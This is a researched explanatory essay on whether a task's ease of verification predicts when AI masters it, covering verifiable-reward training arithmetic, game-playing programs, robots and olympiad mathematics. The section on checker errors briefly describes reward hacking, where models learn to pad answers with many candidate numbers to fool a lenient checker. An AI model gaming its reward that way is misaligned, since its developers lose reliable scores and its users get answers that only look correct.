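# Ease of verification as a predictor of which tasks AI masters first

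## What the claim says and how a check trains a model

Verifiability, or ease of verification, is how quickly, reliably and with few resources a person or a program can judge a proposed result. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to verify because anyone can confirm in a minute or two that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. The benefit of a new diet is hard to verify because it takes years to find out whether people become healthier. Since 2024 many AI researchers have argued that verifiability predicts where AI systems improve. They say AI improved quickly at competition mathematics, programming and games because a machine can mark the results, and lags in strategy and creative work because no machine can mark them well.

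If the argument holds, people can forecast which tasks AI will master first without special knowledge of AI. Long before any model produces a good legal brief or chip layout, they can judge how hard one is to check. The forecast's usefulness depends on exactly what the researchers claim and on how checking a model's work helps it improve.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 Jason Wei, a researcher who had worked on language models at Google and OpenAI, published a short essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He begins by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but Wei says any layperson can quickly see whether it works. (A layperson can see whether the photographs load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so a task may be easy to check in one respect only.) Other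 tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. For example, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

From this Wei draws what he calls "verifier's law". The ease of training AI to do a task, he writes, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Nobody has a unit for verifiability, so "proportional" can only mean that more of one goes with more of the other. He does list the properties that he counts towards it:

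1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from worse to better, where a plain pass or fail cannot.

A mathematics problem with a known numerical answer has every property except a continuous reward, since an answer is either right or wrong. Wei replies that averaging results over many problems gives a graded score. As evidence for the law, he points to AI benchmarks, most of which are easy to check and have been solved, though he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular.

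People can also make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. Competition problems are trivial to mark once someone has written an answer key, and a program that would take hours to read can be judged quickly once someone has written good tests. This complicates any test of the law, because a task's verifiability can change over time as people build checks for it. That work can be expensive. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) report in *RLVE* that building DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems for training, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 hours of processor time.

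In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim points out a further limitation of answer keys. A competition mathematics problem is easy to check only for someone who has the answer. Without the key, Kim observes, checking a final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Training on such problems therefore relies on the hope that skill will carry over to problems without a key. A coding task that comes with its own tests doesn't need a key, so a computer can keep proposing solutions to that task until one passes. Google's AlphaEvolve works this way, generating candidate solutions, scoring them and building new ones from the best.

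In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made the argument about jobs in general in an essay called *Verifiability*. He compares AI with the spread of computing. Someone predicting in the 1980s which jobs computers would change should have asked whether a programmer could specify the job, meaning write down its steps as fixed rules. Typing and bookkeeping could be specified this way. Today programmers set an objective and let training search for a neural network that meets it, so Karpathy would now ask whether somebody can verify the result. He argues that AI's success at a task depends on how far it can "practice" the task, which requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch, efficient, so that many attempts are possible, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt.

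Only Karpathy's list requires that a task be resettable. This rules out much work outside computers, since a surgeon cannot operate on the same patient a thousand times and a company gets one chance at a given merger. Karpathy also requires a score but, unlike Wei, does not require that people agree with it or that it measure the right thing. Maximising clicks on a news page easily meets Karpathy's conditions, but it meets Wei's only if clicks were the real aim.

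Both men expect a jagged profile, in which a model does well on some tasks and poorly on others that seem no harder to people. For tasks that nobody can verify, Karpathy sees two weaker routes. A model may imitate human examples, or the ability may emerge from what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization", though he presents this as a hope.

### Faster, earlier, or eventually

The two essays contain at least three claims, and people often run them together.

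The mildest version of the claim is that AI improves faster at tasks that are easy to check than at tasks that are hard to check. Wei's sentence about the ease of training comes closest to this version. Good evidence would be a learning curve for each kind of task, with similar money and effort spent on both.

The claim that AI reaches a high standard earlier on checkable tasks goes further than the claim that it improves faster on them. A model may start so far below the standard on a checkable task that it gets there late despite rapid progress. On some hard-to-check tasks, it may have learned enough from human writing to start so close to the standard that slow progress is enough. The date of mastery also depends on when people began working on the task and where they set the standard. Researchers usually set it as a pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed.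 For longer work, they also use a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human.

Wei's boldest claim is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, but he doesn't say when. In a second copy of the essay on his website, which uses "verifier's rule" instead of "verifier's law", he states that the rule is not a claim about how long AI would take. He says this to distinguish the rule from the question of whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Wei also means the rule to cover physical tasks, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, provided that people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale.

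A claim without a date is very hard to refute. If AI has so far failed at a checkable task, a defender can say that it will succeed later or that the task has no solution. Wei makes one forecast with a rough date. He believes that any solvable problem with all five properties "will be solved in the next few years", such as finding the smallest hexagon into which 11 unit hexagons fit. Counting from July 2025, those few years have not yet passed.

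Someone who wants to know what AI will master next needs the claim about order, which is also the claim that past cases can test most directly. The mechanism Wei and Karpathy have in mind supports the claim about speed. Inferring order from speed requires extra assumptions about a model's starting ability, and the details of training show how much the predicted order depends on them.

### Where a model's reward comes from

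Language models acquire their abilities in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model reads a vast amount of human-written text and learns to predict each next word from the words before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) credits this stage with the model's general knowledge, its grasp of language and some ability to reason. Each prediction is easy to check with perfect reliability, by comparing it with the actual next word. But this check measures resemblance to human writing, so a model scores as well for accurately predicting a bad essay as for a good one.

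Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, a shorter round of the same kind of learning on good answers that people have written. This also trains the model by imitation, so it requires someone who can produce the right answer, and it does little to make the model better than that person.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts with higher rewards. No one has to demonstrate the task, but someone or something has to supply the rewards, millions of times over. The arguments about verifiability are largely about where those rewards come from.

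People could supply it directly, but they are slow and expensive. The usual solution for conversation and writing has been a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs from human preferences. As Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model then learns scores that make those choices likely, commonly under the assumption that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

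P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point then means that people prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without a human present. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a model in training can find answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

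Some developers instead use a model grader, a language model that grades another model's output. The grader often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria.

When a task has an exact result, a checker, such as an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker or a game score, can set the reward by itself. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### How the idea reached language models

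Karpathy had already made a version of the argument in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He predicted that neural networks would replace hand-written programs in "any domain where repeated evaluation is possible and cheap", so long as the program itself was hard to design. His examples included the board game Go, which has a definitive score, but also speech recognition and machine translation, where results could only be compared with large collections of human examples. He therefore counted matching human examples as evaluation in 2017, but by 2025 he listed imitation among the "weaker means" that remain when a task is not verifiable. Anyone who cites the 2017 essay as an early success for the 2025 claim needs to account for this change.

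The argument became prominent with o1, a model OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through problems at length before answering, and that its performance kept rising with more of this training. OpenAI published very little about the rewards it used, so *o1 a technical primer* attempts to reconstruct the method from outside, starting from hints in the announcement. The o1 results fit the theory that checkable tasks improve fastest, but they don't show how much of the gain came from checkers.

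Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024 in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented project centred on the Allen Institute for AI. They took the usual procedure for learning from human feedback and replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with a known answer, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. They presented the method as a simplification of earlier work, some of which had already used answer matching to improve models' mathematics or program execution to improve their code.

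The gains were modest. In the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the score on a harder set rose from 42.0% to 43.7%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the grade-school score stayed at 93.5%, probably because there was little room to improve. Scores on other skills barely changed, as one would expect if a check mainly improves performance on the task it checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a much larger training run that used an answer key for mathematics and test cases for code, and reported a steep rise in scores on competition problems.

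### Eight attempts at one problem

DeepSeek's training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a procedure that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows what a check can and cannot contribute.

The model attempts the same problem several times. Because it chooses its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Suppose that there are eight and that two reach the right answer. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each attempt, which states how much better or worse the attempt did than its companions:

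advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the words of the two right attempts more probable and those of the six wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Every word in an attempt receives the same advantage, so muddled reasoning that ends in a lucky guess is reinforced as much as a sound derivation. This effect averages out only over many problems.

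Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole adjustment. The adjustment is the direction from the average wrong attempt towards the average right one, multiplied by the standard deviation. The figures for a group of eight are as follows.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Strength of the adjustment |
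|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing. This happens even if the attempts were easily checked and every verdict was correct.

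How often this happens depends on the pass rate. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At a pass rate of 5% it is 66%, and at 10% it is 43%. One remedy is to keep trying until the group has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts this takes as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. A problem that the model solves half the time needs three attempts on average, one with a pass rate of 1% needs about 100, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% needs about 1,000. The remedy cannot work if the pass rate is zero.

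These conditions are common. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which the small model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. With groups of eight attempts, an average of 44% of the problems would give no signal because they were too hard or too easy. Even with groups of 64, the share was 17%. These figures are for one fixed model. For a stronger one, fewer of the problems would be too hard and more would be too easy. All the problems have an answer key, so they are equally verifiable by the usual standard, but a given model can learn far more from some than from others.

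Training experiments point the same way. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and draws new problems until the batch is full. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 42 to 50 when the researchers added this step. They added it after several other changes, and the order may have affected the size of the jump. Zeng and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using programs that can generate endless problems of a given type, such as sorting a list, and check any answer. In one version the problems became harder whenever the model reached 90% accuracy, and in the others the range of difficulty stayed fixed. The type of problem and the checker were the same throughout. The model trained with adjusting difficulty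 did best, while those trained on fixed ranges either stopped learning early or learned slowly.

So this kind of training needs both a check and a model that already succeeds now and then. Wei makes this point in his remarks on reinforcement learning, where he describes using imitation to "bootstrap to nonzero pass rate" before the model learns by practice. Language models get their initial successes mostly from pretraining. Skills that people have written about at length will tend to start with a pass rate above zero, but a skill that people have rarely written about may start at zero and stay there, however easy it is to check.

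Wei's fifth property, a continuous reward, partly solves this problem. Suppose eight attempts at a program all fail, but the best passes six tests out of ten and the worst passes none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the attempts receive different rewards, which GRPO can compare. Many checkable tasks don't provide this kind of partial credit. For example, a wrong answer to a competition problem usually doesn't show how close the attempt was to being correct.

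### When the checker makes mistakes

Wei's fourth property, low noise, matters because even a checker that makes few mistakes can reward more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model answers correctly 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The checker accepts all 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the 145 rewarded answers are wrong.

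The same checker does far less damage on easier problems. When 50% of the model's answers are right, it passes 500 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only 9% of the rewards go to wrong answers. When 1% are right, that share is 91%. A checker's error rate is therefore of little use without knowing how hard the task is for the model, and a checker that worked well in the easy stages of training can fail on the hard problems, where progress matters most.

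How much harm a check's mistakes do depends on their kind. If the check rewards every right answer and a random one in ten wrong answers, training still favors right answers over many attempts, but inefficiently. When the model is right 5% of the time and is trained on groups of eight attempts, more than half of the groups that change the model contain no right answer. Those groups train it to repeat its own errors, which cancel out only when they have nothing in common.

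Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If a checker searches for the correct number anywhere in the answer, an answer that lists twenty candidate numbers will often pass. Training will make such answers more common, and the rate of false passes will climb well above 10%. Researchers call this reward hacking, and DeepSeek gave it as the reason for not using learned reward models for mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company still used reward models for general questions, where it had no checker, but only during the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. Lambert and colleagues saw a milder problem when they added a reward model's scores to the verdicts of their answer key. The results became noisier, and the answer key alone did better.

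Even an exact checker can reject a correct answer, because the same number can be written as a fraction, a decimal or a formula. *DAPO* dealt with this by rewriting its problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, so (3 + √5)/2 became 10. Competition mathematics looks naturally checkable partly because the people who set the competitions and the people who prepare the training data do this kind of work.

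### How many verdicts a day

Machine checking differs most sharply from human judgement in speed and scale. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and a developer can run 1,000 at a time. In 24 hours, the developer can run 8,640 rounds and get 8.64 million verdicts. If the task instead needs an expert who takes half an hour to judge each answer, twenty experts working an eight-hour day give 320 verdicts, so the automatic check produces 27,000 times as many per day.

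*DeepSeek-R1* describes a large training run, for the version called R1-Zero, that lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts, so the whole run needed about 5.3 million verdicts. The automatic check in the example would take roughly 15 hours to produce them, while the twenty experts would need 16,640 working days, which is more than 60 years.

This comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because producing the attempts also takes time. Zeng and colleagues note that generating them is typically the bottleneck in this kind of training. Beyond a certain point, a faster check doesn't speed up training, because it has to wait for answers to mark. A check that takes a minute may therefore work as well as one that takes a second, but one that takes a week, such as growing a cell culture, will not.

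Developers can also extend expert judgement by training a reward model or writing a rubric for a model grader, so that a few thousand human verdicts support millions of automatic ones. DeepSeek removed most of the human judgement when it trained its reward model for helpfulness. It collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had another of its own models choose between the answers in each pair. These methods add noise, which brings a risk of reward hacking. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, but they give up some reliability to get the volume, and how much that matters may vary by task.

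### What would count against the claim

Two kinds of task would be evidence against the claim that AI first masters the tasks that are easiest to verify. One is a task that people could check easily for years while AI remained poor at it. The other is a task that AI learned early even though nobody could check it easily. A few examples of either kind would show that verifiability is one influence among several. If such examples were common, verifiability would be a poor predictor of which tasks AI masters next, even if training on checkable tasks works just as Wei and Karpathy describe.

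Such cases are a fair test only if somebody judges how easy the task is to verify without looking at how AI did on it. Otherwise, people may decide after AI fails at a task that the task must have been harder to check than it looked. The check also has to have existed at the time, in a form developers could use for training, and someone has to have tried. We learn little from an unsolved puzzle that no laboratory cared about.

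Some exceptions already follow from the arithmetic of GRPO. A model will not improve through practice at a task it never passes, even with a flawless checker, and it may start out good at a task with no checker if people have written enough good examples. Defenders of the claim can fairly point to both exceptions, but they are then explaining the outcome by the model's starting point instead of the ease of the check. A forecaster who looked only at the check would still have misjudged when AI would master the task.

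## Board games, video games and robots before language models

Decades before Wei and Karpathy wrote their essays, researchers were training programs on tasks that a machine can score, and most of those tasks were games. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that games are attractive because a computer can easily simulate the board, apply the rules, recognise the end of a game and determine the result.

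A game simulator lets a program start a new game at any time and always identifies the winner correctly. Nearly every board game and video game offers both advantages, yet AI mastered some of these games decades before others. Their history therefore shows what a program needs besides a reliable check.

### Programs that played against themselves

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon to learn backgammon by playing against itself. A neural network estimated the likely result from each position the dice allowed, and the program chose the move with the best estimate. The network started with random weights, so its first moves were random.

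The only reward came at the end of a game. To pass it back to earlier positions, Tesauro adjusted the network after every move t by the following rule:

change in settings = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) × gradient of Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the estimate after move t, and α sets the step size. If the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and then a 60% chance one move later, the rule raises the earlier estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction also applies to positions further back. After the last move, the true result replaces the next estimate.

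Tesauro's program Neurogammon, trained on expert games, won a computer championship in 1989. A later network that was given only the raw board became about as good after playing 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed descriptions of a position, TD-Gammon passed every earlier program. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. *TD-Gammon*, a set of course slides, reports 1.5 million training games.

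Tesauro thought that backgammon suited this method unusually well. Because of the dice, and because checkers mostly move forward, even two random players eventually finish a game, so the network always receives a reward. Random players may take thousands of moves to finish, compared with 50 or 60 for people. In a game without dice, two random players could repeat the same moves forever. Backgammon also has simple rules of thumb, such as avoiding exposed checkers, that soon make a program better than a human beginner. Tesauro expected such rules to help less in chess and Go.

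Go took much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, but no program beat a top professional at Go on equal terms until AlphaGo, built by the London laboratory DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. A computer can determine the winner with certainty in backgammon, chess and Go, so ease of verification cannot explain why success at Go came about twenty years after success at backgammon.

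AlphaGo began by imitating moves from human games and then improved through self-play. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Before each move, the program used these suggestions to search ahead, which usually led to a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choice and the game's eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess and played 44 million training games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

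Self-play also keeps the difficulty near the level at which a program learns most, because a program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games. The opponent improves whenever the program does, so nobody has to write harder problems.

AI systems needed more help to learn longer games. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game in which a match lasts about 45 minutes, though with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI reported that the system had played the equivalent of 45,000 years over ten months. It also received small rewards during matches, such as for collecting gold, so that it didn't have to learn from wins and losses alone. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest league in the strategy game StarCraft II that year, started by imitating human players.

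### A score that almost never arrives

A program playing against a copy of itself is almost certain to win sometimes. Many video games have no such opponent, and a beginner may play for days without scoring.

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind took TD-Gammon as their starting point in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their program, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s, from the images on the screen, with the game's score as the reward. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) gives the results of a 2015 version on 57 games, where 100% stands for a human tester's score. DQN's mean was 228%, raised by very high scores on a few games, but its median was only 79%.

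DQN's worst Atari game was Montezuma's Revenge. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that after 200 hours of play, DQN had scored no points and did no better than random button presses. The player explores a labyrinth of rooms and scores the first points by reaching a key. Getting there requires climbing ladders and avoiding a skull, and a wrong jump is often fatal.

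*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) explains why DQN failed. DQN chose among 18 actions every four frames and explored by occasionally choosing at random, which made learning "virtually impossible" when the first reward required a long and consistent series of actions. Random choices would produce a specific series of just ten actions about once in 3.6 trillion tries. People do better because they know from experience that keys open doors and skulls are dangerous. DQN lacked this knowledge, so its pass rate was effectively zero.

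More computing power alone did little to solve this problem. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) describes a later system, Ape-X DQN, that processed 50,000 frames a second. The console shows 60 frames a second, so Ape-X DQN could process DQN's 200 hours of play in less than 15 minutes. But even a thousand times as many attempts make little difference when the chance of success is one in trillions.

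Researchers made progress by changing how the agent reached the score. One method gave the agent intermediate goals, such as touching a particular object, and averaged around 400 points. Another added a bonus for unfamiliar screens, which encouraged the agent to enter new rooms before it had scored anything. A version of Ape-X that also learned from an expert's recorded play completed the first level.

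Go-Explore, developed at Uber, made fuller use of the simulator. It saved promising situations and returned to them directly to explore further, so it didn't have to replay the steps leading up to them. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* describes a separate stage that then made the solution robust, because a recorded series of button presses fails as soon as anything in the game changes. Its developers reported a mean score above 43,000 in 2019, while the human tester had averaged less than 5,000. In 2020, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a single system succeeded at all 57 games by using a second controller to guide its learning.

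That result came seven years after the first Atari paper, and the game's score was exact throughout. The improvements came from bonuses, human examples and saved positions, all of which helped the program reach a reward.

In NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, the player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and escape with it, which usually takes tens of thousands of moves. Death ends the game, and each new game has a different dungeon, so a program cannot memorise a route. NetHack runs very fast on a computer. In a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, programs with hand-written rules clearly beat those trained by reinforcement learning, and none of the entries finished the game.

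Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, NetHack awards points often, but a player can collect many of them by fighting weak monsters near the surface, without getting closer to the amulet. A program that maximises points may therefore learn little about winning. Escaping with the amulet is an unambiguous sign of winning, but it happens too rarely to train on.

### Robots, where every attempt takes time

Tesauro warned in 1995 that robot control might not have the advantage of a fully simulated environment. Wei similarly argues that AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one because digital iteration is faster.

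Checking whether a robot has succeeded is often simple, since a camera can show whether a plug is in its socket or a shirt is folded. But each attempt takes time, and then someone has to pull out the plug or crumple the shirt again. If an attempt and its reset take one minute, a robot working day and night makes 1,440 attempts a day. It would need almost five months to match the 200,000 games of Tesauro's early network and about 84 years to match AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. More robots would shorten this time, but each one costs money, wears out and needs supervision.

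One solution is to practise in simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube this way. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network learned to move the fingers. No simulator reproduced the friction, weight and flexibility of the real hand and cube exactly, so OpenAI varied these properties between simulated attempts and automatically widened the range as the network improved. Learning to control thousands of slightly different simulated hands made the network more likely to work on the real one.

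OpenAI's robot hand practiced in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. OpenAI reported that the real hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case. The simulator could check without error whether the simulated cube was solved, but for robots even an error-free check in simulation can be an unreliable guide to performance in the real world.

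Leading robot systems of 2025 relied more on human demonstrations. Developers first trained a network on recordings of people operating robots, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used this method on real robot arms for tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer's circuit board. People gave a few demonstrations and took over when the robot went wrong, while a second network used camera images to classify each attempt as a success or failure. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time, about twice as often as robots that had only imitated people.

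In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to longer jobs, including making espresso and assembling boxes. It reported, based on its own measurements, that learning from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved the failure rate.

Luo's robots needed far fewer attempts than the game-playing programs because demonstrations and corrections kept them close to success. But each network learned only one task in one setting. Real attempts are slow, which would be a much larger problem if the training had to be repeated for every object and room in a house.

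### Language models at the same games

Chess was not among the first things language models mastered, even though it was still as easy to check as before and chess programs were already far better than any human when language models arrived. An easy check alone therefore does not ensure that language models master a task early.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that strong reasoning on other tasks did not carry over to chess. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low-effort setting, was rated 758 Elo against chess engines. On this scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and many club players are rated around 1,500. Other tests give higher ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led one leaderboard in April 2026 with 1,869, according to *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026). The two tests used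 different opponents and procedures, so the gap between these ratings does not measure progress.

A fixed set of puzzles gives a clearer trend. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 100 newly generated positions in which the chess engine Stockfish found a single best move. In December 2025 the best model solved less than 40% of them. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Five human players tried a sample of 20 puzzles, and the best two, one of them rated 2,400, each solved 75%. That sample was slightly harder than the full set, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably more than 11 percentage points behind them.

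Princeton's Queen, a chess-playing language model released in October 2026, shows how much depends on practice at the game itself. Its designers took a small language model and placed inside it a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the ratings from the Princeton paper as 2,987 for the engine's network, 2,697 for Queen and 514 for the language model alone, which lost all 32 of its games. Both parts had the same rules and the same perfect check available, but only the engine's network had learned from millions of games.

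Language models have since improved quickly at other games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data may have included a good deal about it. But Astra also won 35% of its attempts at the hardest level of the 2026 sequel, which much less had been written about. That level is easier than the original's hardest level, and top players win about 95% of their attempts at it.

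Playing a game repeatedly is also different from training on it with reinforcement learning, which changes the network itself. Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers several times while keeping their own notes, which left the network unchanged. It reports that scores stayed roughly flat in the early experiments, and that even a detailed strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, leaving the models far below an expert's 20. Since the release of Astra, the best models have scored higher on average than the median human player.

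These results show that a task's verifiability says little about how well a general model performs it when outsiders don't know whether the model was trained on it. They cannot show how fast a language model would improve if a company trained it on chess as intensively as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, because developers rarely publish which games they use in training.

### Certainty, repetition and reachable rewards

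Certainty of the verdict explains the least of any property on Wei's list about the order in which AI mastered these tasks, because backgammon, Go and Montezuma's Revenge all had it from the beginning. Certainty still matters, since a program trained on a wrong score would learn to pursue the wrong goal, as NetHack's points suggest. But Luo's robots learned well from a network's imperfect judgement of camera images.

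AI mastered Go before household chores because attempts at Go are much easier to repeat. Wei's list includes the speed of checking a result but omits the time needed to produce one, so a robot's task can meet his speed criterion even if the robot learns slowly. Karpathy's requirements that a task be resettable and allow many attempts better explain this slow learning.

The most important condition was a reward that the program could reach from its current level of skill. Luo's robots had one and learned a task in a couple of hours, whereas DQN learned nothing in 200 hours of Montezuma's Revenge because it never found the key that would have earned it a reward. Faster simulation would not have helped. Wei's continuous reward comes closest to this condition, but whether a reward is reachable also depends on the learner, since a person who has seen a ladder before can reach the same key.

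## Mathematics, from final answers to full proofs

Mathematics is the strongest case for the claim that AI first masters the tasks that are easiest to check. It allows a closer comparison than games do because it includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. A program can instantly compare a final answer with an answer key, but an expert normally has to follow every step of a written proof to check it. If ease of checking decides the order, models should have mastered final answers before proofs.

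### Training on answers alone

The founding result for language models is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The mathematics training used 26,000 exam and competition questions, from regional contests to international olympiads. The model was rewarded for matching the answer key and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but no person or machine judged the reasoning itself.

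*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training (from about 5 of the 30 questions to about 23). When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the single-attempt score as 71.0%. The figure therefore depends somewhat on the version of the results, but the rise is large either way.

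The model's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work for mistakes. DeepSeek had not trained it to do this. But DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model had probably seen this kind of reasoning before.

DeepSeek expected such methods to solve any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex for humans. This resembles the law that Wei published six months later. But DeepSeek had left mathematical proofs out of the training because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

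### The same models on proofs

In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al.) tested leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks strong school students for six full proofs. The researchers ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have trained on them. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experienced olympiad competitors independently marked every solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points across the six problems.

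DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. On the USAMO, it averaged 2.0 points out of 42, or about 5%. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 and its o3-mini 0.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the early models, with 10.3, or about 25%. Petrov and colleagues later added newer models, and a May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among these, with 12.6.

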